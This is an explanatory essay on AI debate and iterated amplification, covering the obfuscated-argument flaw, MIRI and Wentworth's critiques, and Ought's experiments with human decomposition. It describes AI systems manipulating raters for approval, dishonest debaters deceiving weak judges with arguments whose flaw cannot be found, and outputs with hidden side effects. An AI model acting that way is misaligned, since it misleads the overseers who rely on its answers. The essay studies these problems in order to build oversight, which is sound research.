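# Why research on AI debate and amplification continued after critics judged it hopeless

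## Debate, amplification and the flaw found in 2020

In 2018, OpenAI researchers published debate and iterated amplification, two proposals for training AI systems on tasks too hard for an unaided person to judge. They belong to a field now called scalable oversight, which develops methods for giving AI systems accurate training feedback on such tasks. Both proposals rely on decomposition, which means repeatedly splitting a question into smaller ones until a person can answer or check each one.

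### Why approval is a poor teacher

A machine-learning system improves by using a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. In the game of Go, the signal is the final score. For sorting photographs, it is a label that a person supplies. People can also judge some things they could not do themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which is hard to steer but easy to recognise. But people cannot supply a reliable signal for work they cannot judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) mentions economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network as tasks that a single person can neither do nor evaluate. Waiting for results is possible but slow, since data on whether a city chose the right transit system might arrive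 ten years late.

When developers cannot measure a goal, they usually train on a proxy. For example, a company that wants its system to benefit people, but cannot measure that, trains it to get high ratings from users. Christiano and colleagues warn that a strong learner may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. The system need not be malicious for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever raises the rating. If the judge cannot check the work, a persuasive wrong answer is rated as highly as a right one.

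### Amplification and its limit

Iterated amplification tries to build a better judge out of a person and the AI system itself. One round goes like this:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and writes down some subquestions.
2. Copies of the current AI assistant answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches the assistant to give that final answer directly, with no person and no subquestions.
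5. The person starts again, now with a better assistant.

At first the assistant answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions. The assistant learns to copy those answers, and the person can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions. The assistant learns those answers too, and the process repeats. If the person always asks two subquestions, then after one round the assistant imitates one person working alone, after two rounds a person with two helpers, and after ten rounds a hierarchy of 1,023 people. This is how Christiano and colleagues hope to approximate an "exponentially large team" of copies of one person, though the count ignores whatever each imitation loses.

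Their worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the construction question splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The person decides how to weigh cost against convenience, and the assistant is supposed to learn those value judgements along with the facts. The split does not have to be efficient. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the assistant can learn from their answers, and the next round begins with a slightly better assistant.

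Amplification assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of an assistant so that they do better than a single copy. The 2018 experiments could not test this on real-world tasks. Christiano and colleagues used five puzzles with known solutions, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split the problems into smaller ones. On those puzzles, amplification came close to the performance of ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The results also suggested that the training loop was stable, but the researchers wrote that the experiments did not "shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". In OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated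 amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei described the idea as being in its very early stages.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is what amplification would reach if every imitation were perfect and the rounds never stopped. It consists of a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. When Daniel Filan interviewed the OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes for his podcast AXRP in April 2021, she explained it with the example of planning a holiday: one copy of you looks up flights, another looks up climates, another checks the travel restrictions, and you choose a destination from what they report. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as a standard. Everyone in this tree of copies is trying to give a good answer, so the hope is that the tree's answers are intended to serve the person's interests, and that the same is true of answers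 from an AI system that reproduces them. A good part of the later dispute is about how much such a tree could actually work out.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In a debate, two AI systems, normally copies of one model, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer, because training should have favoured answers that hold up against a strong opponent.

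The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They again use the choice of a holiday as their example. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that your passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii at that stage, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her first proposal.

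All the possible points and counterpoints in this exchange form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path down it, without anyone listing everything relevant about beaches, prices and the weather in February. If both sides are strong, each steers towards the weakest spot in the other's case, so the result of that one path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can compare two Go professionals by watching one game and counting the score.

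Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. This judge can decide the problems in the class P on its own, and those in NP if one adviser gives it an answer to check. If two opposed advisers argue for polynomially many turns, the judge must decide whether there is a first move x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further move x₂, and so on, with the judge's program H(q, x₀, x₁, …) returning "yes" at the end. Problems of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, so the judge can decide any of them if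 both advisers play optimally.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and how many are in the lower and upper halves of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, the judge checks the sum, and Bob again names a false count. After a thousand halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests it. If Alice's total was false, her claim about that number is false too, so the judge can catch her with about a thousand sums and one primality test.

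Bob, though, had to know at every turn which half was false. The fastest method for counting primes that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps here, more than any computer could ever run. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computation. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues were open about both assumptions and added that the complexity results were "analogies only".

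*AI safety via debate* reported one small experiment alongside its theory. The judge was an image classifier, and the images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Shown six random pixels of a digit, the classifier named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a label and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This was encouraging, but the debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and a pixel cannot mislead in the way a sentence can. The paper also listed reasons to worry, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear and that training a system to be convincing may amount to training it to deceive.

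### Debates between people

Language models in 2018 were far too weak to produce a debate worth judging, so researchers had people debate instead. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described an OpenAI team's work in the second half of 2019. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported in December 2020 where that work had led.

The debaters knew physics and the judges did not. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. An honest debater defended the true answer and a dishonest debater defended a false one. One problem was about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt.

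The dishonest side then repeatedly found ways to win or stall, and each time the researchers changed the rules to stop it. In free-form debate, for instance, when the honest debater pointed to a flaw, the dishonest one could pretend that the criticism had meant something else, or change the subject. Barnes and Christiano therefore moved to a structured format, in which each side states a set of claims and every round narrows the dispute to one of them.

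The remaining problem was how to choose which claim to examine. When two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a judge who knows no physics can only guess which accusation to pursue. The debaters know better, so the new rules let them choose but deducted a little from their score for doing so. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains the lost points by exposing it, while a dishonest one who keeps examining sound claims keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

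Ambiguity was harder to fix. In the iceberg problem, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of the argument and the ice plus the air bubble inside it in another, whichever was convenient. The remedy was cross-examination. One can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and later ask the copy what it meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to it. Human debaters cannot be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

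Uncertain claims also let a dishonest debater win by exaggerating. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the exaggerator wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule that penalizes errors more heavily the more confident the debater was. On a logarithmic score, the honest debater in this example loses 0.098 points on average and the exaggerator loses 0.184, so exaggerating no longer helps.

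### The argument with a flaw that nobody can find

One tactic, the obfuscated argument, still worked after all of these repairs. It is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flaw, though both know the conclusion is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the flaw with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a standard test shows that the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, claiming that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. X is chosen so that, as far as either side can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false but cannot say which, because anyone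 who could do so repeatedly as the range narrows could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake without being able to say where.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate. The proof about the primality test is fairly short, and a judge might well see that an error in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The example only illustrates the kind of problem they had in mind. A second example, from formal logic, shows how easily an argument of this kind can be made larger. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but a judge who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater then defends each of the two in the same way with new statements, which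 makes four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten doublings there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and each looks as sound as the others.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the debaters cannot point to it. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1%. For an even chance, the judge would have to check 500 steps, and the debate would then save very little work. If 100 steps were wrong, ten checks would find at least one error about 65% of the time. Random checking therefore protects against arguments that need many errors to reach a false conclusion, but fails when one error is enough.

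The judge cannot reject every long argument of this kind, because true conclusions often need long arguments too. A dishonest debater facing an honest argument of 1,000 steps can claim that each step has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If the judge accepts that and treats the steps as independent, the probability that the whole argument holds drops to 37%. Every step the judge inspects is correct in the honest case, but almost every one is also correct in the dishonest case, and Barnes and Christiano could not find a rule that distinguished the two.

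One reader of the post suggested fixing the problem with a second debate about whether the first argument is of the suspicious type. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would work, because an expert's suspicion may be only a feeling, from having solved many physics problems, that this approach will get messy. A lay judge cannot check that feeling. Another reader suggested that both sides write out their full arguments in advance in language the judge can follow, which works only when the arguments are short enough to write out.

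Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people debating in ordinary language could build such traps, apparently for every physics problem the team had been studying, and that the resulting arguments did not look like cryptographic tricks. Barnes and Christiano published sample arguments but no win rates, and Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had constructed a number of these arguments, examined them, and become pessimistic. That is decent evidence that the tactic exists, but it does not show how often a trained model would find it or how often it would beat a well-prepared judge.

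### The assumption that broke

The 2018 theorem assumed that the debaters had unlimited computation. Such a debater can always find the flaw in an argument, however long, just as Bob could always name the false half in the prime-counting game. Nobody had expected real systems to have this ability. Barnes and Christiano explain that the hope was that a capable model would represent a problem compactly, and that debate would let it spell out only the parts a judge needed to see. Obfuscated arguments defeat that hope because their structure may be unrelated to how the model represents the problem. A model may correctly classify a conclusion as false and still be unable to identify which of a thousand unfamiliar steps is wrong.

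Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters, like the judge, can run only for polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is far below PSPACE. MA contains roughly the problems for which somebody can write down a complete proof of manageable length and a checker can verify it with the help of some coin flips. This limit also makes debate look less necessary, since debaters who can write out their whole proofs might as well do so and let a model trained to imitate a human checker read them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a later attempt at repair, described a closely related limit of the 2018 framework, which required the honest side to be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

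The loss matters outside complexity theory because much expertise cannot be turned, in any reasonable time, into an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write such an argument, because the confidence comes from concepts and habits built up over many problems. Barnes and Christiano expected the same of AI systems, whose most useful knowledge may consist of patterns in their training data.

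Barnes and Christiano thought the problem also affected amplification, even though amplification involves no opponent who profits from confusion. In a comment under the post, Barnes explained that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. A tree of subquestions based on a bad decomposition can reach a false answer and still look, from the top, like a tree that reaches the truth. Telling them apart may mean unpacking the entire tree, which is the work amplification was supposed to save. Barnes and Christiano called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" for both methods. They thought debate might still let people verify arguments too large to follow unaided, but those arguments might have to stay small relative to the computing power spent on training. They also believed that many important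 decisions could not be justified by arguments that small.

Outside critics were sceptical before this result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 under another name, had long worked on a mathematical theory of reliable reasoning and goals for an ideal agent. Yudkowsky and others at or close to MIRI had argued from early on that building a trustworthy, very capable system out of small pieces that humans could check would not work.

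By the end of 2020, prominent critics considered the approach hopeless, and the people who knew it best had found a flaw they could not fix. Barnes soon moved to other work, but others continued. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published new debate protocols in 2023. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, outlined how debate might support an argument that a system is safe. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) added more theory in February, and in September a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute produced *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

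## The technical case that decomposition cannot work

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up his objections to iterated amplification in March 2018, more than two years before Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. MIRI published the objections with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argued against both amplification and debate on different grounds, using what he had seen of ordinary companies.

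The critics made three claims, which need different evidence. The mildest is that the scheme fails as it stands. Christiano more or less accepted this, calling the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate and saying that nobody claimed to have finished. A broader claim is that there are many problems people cannot factor, or split into pieces to solve separately. Wentworth's argument depends on this claim, and experiments with people can provide evidence about it. The third, from Yudkowsky, is that the scheme cannot produce a powerful aligned system, one that reliably pursues what its makers intend, "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". This could be true even if people could factor every problem, because it concerns how the AI assistants inside the scheme become trustworthy.

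### Good people inside a machine they do not understand

Yudkowsky began with a point he expected Christiano to grant, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows only English answers questions sensibly in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. On Yudkowsky's reading, the room can understand Chinese while the person inside does not, so that person cannot use the room to order the dish they would like. He also imagined many kind and honest people operating the parts of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules. Their kindness would not affect the program, because none of them could see what it was doing. Allowing them to break the rules for reasons of conscience would not help, because they could not tell when to do so.

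Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each live for a single day and pass along the phone numbers of others, with nobody understanding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He assumed that a person's good intentions can guide only what that person understands. If the bureaucracy works out something that no member understands, it is not obvious how the members' intentions could govern it, so some further assumption is needed. Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano had in mind.

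Christiano answered that he had never claimed a brain is aligned because its neurons are. He thought systems become misaligned because some process inside them searches hard for whatever scores well on the wrong measure. He planned to build weak agents without such a search, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat.

That supplies the missing assumption, so nobody in the tree has to understand the whole problem. But the argument still requires showing that the combining step never starts a harmful search, which Christiano did not claim to have done. When Yudkowsky suggested that a large enough bureaucracy might run a search for whatever wins its members' approval, and so learn to manipulate them, Christiano agreed that this would mean being "back to square one".

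### The Hessian-free example

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a system could not do. Yudkowsky picked the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The simplest methods use only the slope of the error, while this one also uses its curvature. The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers, but the method doesn't need to write it out. Yudkowsky wanted an example with no everyday metaphor behind it. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design.

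Suppose copies of a bright person run one after another, each starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and running for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra. Each copy can leave notes for the next, but the next has the same starting knowledge and the same time limit. The only way Yudkowsky could see for them to invent the method was to carry out the steps of a larger program that did the understanding for them. Each copy would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, and its good character would be irrelevant.

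The one-day limit matters because Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But the scheme learns from recorded examples of people working, and he thought nobody could collect enough examples if each one took a month.

He also objected to Christiano's favourite comparison, the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, a network learns to predict what the search would find, and the better network then improves the next search. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the process an outside check. He contrasted this with a hypothetical Go network that plays a little better the longer it runs, and a second network trained to predict the first one's result after 100 steps. Repeating this process stops producing progress at the limit of the original network's judgement, because nothing outside the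 network indicates whether its play is improving. Amplification likewise relies only on the person's judgement. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but said this did not worry him because he expected people, even those with little time, to reach good enough answers eventually.

Christiano proposed to "actually run the experiment", though not on the Hessian example itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought some feasible tasks looked even harder, and he wanted to know which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as a test. He described the dispute as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed. Yudkowsky did not prove that a vast tree of workers who each had one day could never get to calculus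 and beyond, nor did Christiano explain how it would.

### Doing X and only X

Suppose you ask an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can test the program on a thousand cubes, but no number of these tests would reveal whether it also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem. Developers can easily check and reward an output for doing X, but it is much harder to check that the system made the output for X and nothing else.

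An exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem, since its output would contain only what that person would have put there. This was the part of Christiano's thinking that Yudkowsky found exciting. But Christiano did not expect perfect imitation to be possible, and he hoped to solve the problem in two other ways. One was what he called informed oversight, in which a smarter system checks a weaker one and can see enough of its inner workings to tell whether it chose an action for some hidden effect. The other was to develop techniques for finding the situations in which a system is most likely to behave badly, or for showing that there are none.

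Neither existed. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed" if someone convinced him that either was impossible. A good deal of the scheme's safety therefore depended on things other than decomposition, and it would have needed them even if every question had been split perfectly.

### What a faithful copy would cost

Yudkowsky thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pen and paper. Similarly, he argued, only a superintelligence could imitate human beings perfectly. Whoever trained it would have a dangerous system before the safety scheme began, and others could build dangerous systems sooner, because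 a system can be dangerous with less ability than perfect imitation requires.

A cruder imitation is easier to build, but it matters how the copy falls short. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was identical except for an IQ five points lower. That comfort does not extend to a system that merely passes for human in conversation, because such a test cannot rule out differences that a human judge is unable to detect.

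Christiano had earlier suggested a way to get faithful imitations of people from untrusted systems: train a million varied predictors of human behaviour, look for cases where they disagree, and check those cases against a real person. Yudkowsky estimated how many checks this would take. Suppose a dishonest predictor matches an honest one except that it reserves a millionth of its probability for harmful messages. Each time a real person gives an ordinary answer, the odds in favour of the honest predictor grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 10⁻⁶). After n answers, they have grown by a factor of about e^(n/1,000,000), which is less than 3 to 1 after a million answers and about 1,100 to 1 after seven million. Among a million predictors, some dishonest ones could also gain a lead of 1,000 to 1 by luck, so he doubled the figure to 14 million answers. If each answer takes a person a day, that comes to about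 38,000 years of human thought.

Yudkowsky was not sure of this calculation and suspected that the total might apply to each bad predictor separately. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of answers per bad predictor. By then he had become pessimistic about the whole idea and preferred to work on verifying and inspecting systems. Yudkowsky said he could accept a system that ran around 20 times slower if his other objections were met, but Christiano thought that even a 10-times slowdown would almost certainly be fatal, because less careful rivals would get there first.

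Christiano's main reply was that the copies do not have to be good imitations. He wanted a setup in which a poor imitation makes mistakes "all over the place" without starting to pursue anything harmful. Poor imitation would then reduce the copies' ability, which amplification is supposed to restore, but leave their alignment intact. Yudkowsky doubted that such a setup existed. A copy weak enough to be harmless might be too weak to be useful, or might no longer resemble a person in the ways that matter.

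### Alignment one step at a time

In a 2017 Facebook exchange, Christiano had explained why he was more hopeful than this. He agreed that people facing an arbitrarily powerful black box would lose. But before anyone produces an aligned system with an IQ of 200, he wrote, they can produce one with an IQ of 199, so the supervising system is always nearly as capable as the one in training. He wanted to "maintain alignment as an inductive invariant", meaning a property that holds at the start and still holds after every step. The first system in the series would be weaker than a person and much like the AI systems of the day.

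If this works, the scheme doesn't need to start with an aligned superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would raise two objections. A learning process strong enough to produce even the first useful assistant might already be strong enough to produce hidden optimisers with aims of their own. And climbing from 199 to 200 might be so slow that somebody else builds the 200 directly. Christiano answered that the first assistant would resemble existing systems, so anyone worried about hidden optimisers ought to be able to say what those systems could not safely do. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that improved through a sequence of players learning to imitate one another. Yudkowsky's objection about Go applies here, because the game's score catches errors that a person might miss.

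Christiano had argued by induction that the scheme could avoid starting from a superintelligence, provided that each amplification step preserves the system's alignment. In the same exchange, he named the possibility that this might be impossible as one of his worst concerns. Yudkowsky had given reasons to doubt that alignment would be preserved, but he had not shown that it could not be.

### One bad subproblem

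Wentworth's 2022 criticism, which has little to do with superintelligence, was a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions, and he warned readers that he did not endorse all of it on reflection. He recalled that when he first heard about HCH in 2019, it was "immediately very obvious" to him that it was "hopeless". He nicknamed it the Infinite Bureaucracy. Debate reminded him of an extremely long jury trial, and he did not think juries had a good record of accuracy.

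He accepted that some problems factor well. Production lines and competitive markets both divide up work successfully, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a plan that relies on decomposition to make AI safe works only if people can factor every subproblem that comes up, and the subproblems of those. One that they cannot split without missing something crucial is enough to spoil the result. For example, if people can factor 95% of subproblems and failures are independent, the chance of factoring all 50 subproblems in a plan is about 8%.

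The calculation assumes that there is no way round a blocked subproblem, which is debatable because people can often approach a question differently when the first split fails. One commenter also noted that the assistants in iterated amplification improve each round, so a tree can fail at an important problem today as long as the next round does better. That is a fair point about the method as Christiano and colleagues described it, where a small gain per round is enough. But if there are problems that no split can solve, the gains stop.

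Wentworth's evidence came from human organisations. A business owner knows what a contract is supposed to achieve but knows no law, while a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner needs. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a lawyer to get a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to close this gap, but they have not closed it. He had seen the same problem himself with product designers and programmers.

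Another commenter, who had worked on engineering teams, agreed. He wrote that ten people can design something better than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps. The best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will see it. If you replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time, the project would fail.

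A reader objected that successful start-ups usually employ more than a hundred people, so large groups do get things done. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours as one person. For decomposition to work, a group has to succeed without any member doing a large share of the thinking, and big companies don't show that this is possible.

His other argument was about how errors spread. A person far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and reply, with an argument, that whoever asked the top-level question urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next person up passes it on. In a tree of a million people, a lapse rate of one in ten thousand would produce a hundred such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top whether or not they were true. This selection does harm even if everyone involved is honest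 and careful on the whole. In amplification, it would be a second way the person at the top could be misled, besides the hidden bad decompositions that Barnes had described in 2020.

Some readers suggested that HCH could spend 99% of its effort checking itself. Wentworth answered that the people in the tree would have to design those checks, which looked about as hard as solving the alignment problem. He was less sure that selection for persuasive messages would be a problem in a society of copies of himself, since they would watch for it. He said he would be a lot more optimistic if the copies could run experiments and not just argue.

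### Are organisations a fair comparison?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, was sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth had relied too heavily on the comparison with companies. People in a company have different interests, even when most of them are trying to help, while copies of one person share the same goals. Companies also have to economise on staff, whereas HCH, at least in theory, has unlimited free labour. Dai pointed out that in economic theories of why firms are organised as they are, the main inefficiencies come from conflicts of interest, and most would disappear if everyone in the model wanted the same thing.

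Wentworth had read some of the same economics but thought the hard part was finding out which piece of work had contributed what, even when everyone is on the same side. Prices, for instance, give people information about what things cost others, as well as a reason to care. He had also worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another commenter supported him with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other but still spent hours every week negotiating rules about who could do what. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that everyone would pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Dai granted that prices help here but did not think the example settled much, because HCH can put plenty of effort into working out how much one person's choices harm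 another.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, added two more differences between AI bureaucracies and human ones. An AI bureaucracy uses one model throughout, so its designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and have every copy follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. And after 100 rounds in which each agent asks two questions, the method approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which might do things that no human organisation can. The argument from size did not persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He did accept the point about shared protocols, but said that if the scheme depended on them, its proponents should make them its main focus and treat testing them on people as a high priority.

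Dai's objection weakens the inference from companies to HCH but gives no positive reason to expect that HCH would work. It does little to weaken the engineer's laser example, where the problem is that each person knows only some of the relevant facts, and having shared goals doesn't change that.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit research lab whose board included Christiano, tested how well people can solve problems in small pieces, a subject it called factored cognition. After its first round of trials, Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the group answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Software gave each person one small piece of a question at a time, generally for 90 seconds, and they could answer it or pass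 subquestions on to others.

Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours each, so it finished only a few. The participants seemed to need more time and practice rather than a different task, and Ought was confident they could learn to solve such questions reliably. Ought judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and said these trials were meant to improve its methods, not to provide substantial evidence either way.

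Ought's other trial, based on an idea of Shlegeris's, was a relay. A programmer had ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle from the website Project Euler, then handed over notes and code to a new player who had seen none of the work. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle went through 41 players without being solved, probably because nobody had time to find a mistake in a single line of code. Another attempt missed the right answer by about one part in a hundred million.

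Wentworth thought the relay confirmed what people learn from working at any company. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone. Another participant said the notes sometimes ran to ten pages and took her full ten minutes to read. At other times, an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which she could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

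Four out of 40 is also weaker evidence against decomposition than it sounds. Each puzzle got an average of seven attempts, or 70 minutes of work, and Ought estimated that a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many puzzles therefore got no more time than one person might have needed without handovers. Ought also noted that some players could not have solved these puzzles under any conditions, and it never carefully compared the relay with people working alone. Ben Goldhaber, who led the relay, later said that it had not been particularly informative about the larger question.

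The outcome did not surprise every supporter of the approach. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that a puzzle of this kind would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns, or over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. He remembered Ought choosing the hardest cases on purpose. That makes failure less damaging to the theory, but it also means that a failed trial could not have settled much.

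Both trials used tasks that a capable person can do alone, so they could measure how much time people lose by splitting up the work, and the loss was large. Yudkowsky's example is about whether people who each do a piece of the work can reach an understanding that none of them could reach in the time each is given. The relay comes closest to testing this, since ten minutes was often too short to grasp the whole puzzle, and its results mildly favor the critics. Neither trial tested his claim about superintelligence, because the workers were human and the question of whether a trained imitation would stay faithful didn't arise.

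In 2019 Ought moved from producing answers in pieces to checking arguments in pieces. In the experiment described in Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, even when it was false, using subclaims and quotations from the review, and a second expert picked quotations to undermine it. The judges never saw the review, and each evaluated single steps of the argument without seeing the others. The claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

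The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claims were guessing. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice, accuracy dropped to 59%, and four in ten of the claims the method accepted were false. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle". Ought also could not tell whether two levels worked better than one. This second problem matters more for amplification, which depends on deeper trees working better.

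One of the errors shows the difficulty that the engineer had described. The false claim was that the film was about a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered, and the second expert could not fit it into a quotation of 200 characters. The rules were part of the problem, because they let that expert only quote, not explain. Ought proposed to allow explanations and build larger trees but had not yet tried either, so the experiment could not separate the effect of splitting up a problem from that of the character limit.

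## The charge of misdirected effort

Even if the critics are right that debate and amplification will never make a very capable AI system trustworthy, it doesn't follow that nobody should work on them. In the 1970s the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true or at least as the best account available, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. Scientists often pursue theories they do not accept, and Laudan thought this reasonable when a young theory was making faster progress than its established rivals. The people in this dispute did not use his terms, but the terms help separate the claim that these methods will fail from the claim that working on them is a waste of time.

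In an exchange that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky's general objection to Paul Christiano's scheme was that too many details were unsettled. Whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer seemed to deal with it while making another worse, and Yudkowsky could not find a single set of choices on which everything worked at once. He called the problems severe, but he also wrote, with exact imitation in mind, "I continue to be excited about Paul's thinking".

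In 2022, Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, reviewed about a dozen plans for making AI safe. One he liked was Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which asks whether very different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts. Soares rejected its main hypothesis and expected the work to fail, but he praised it because success would solve a large part of the problem that worried him most. He would start to think the odds were good if a hundred projects like that were under way, each fairly independent of the others.

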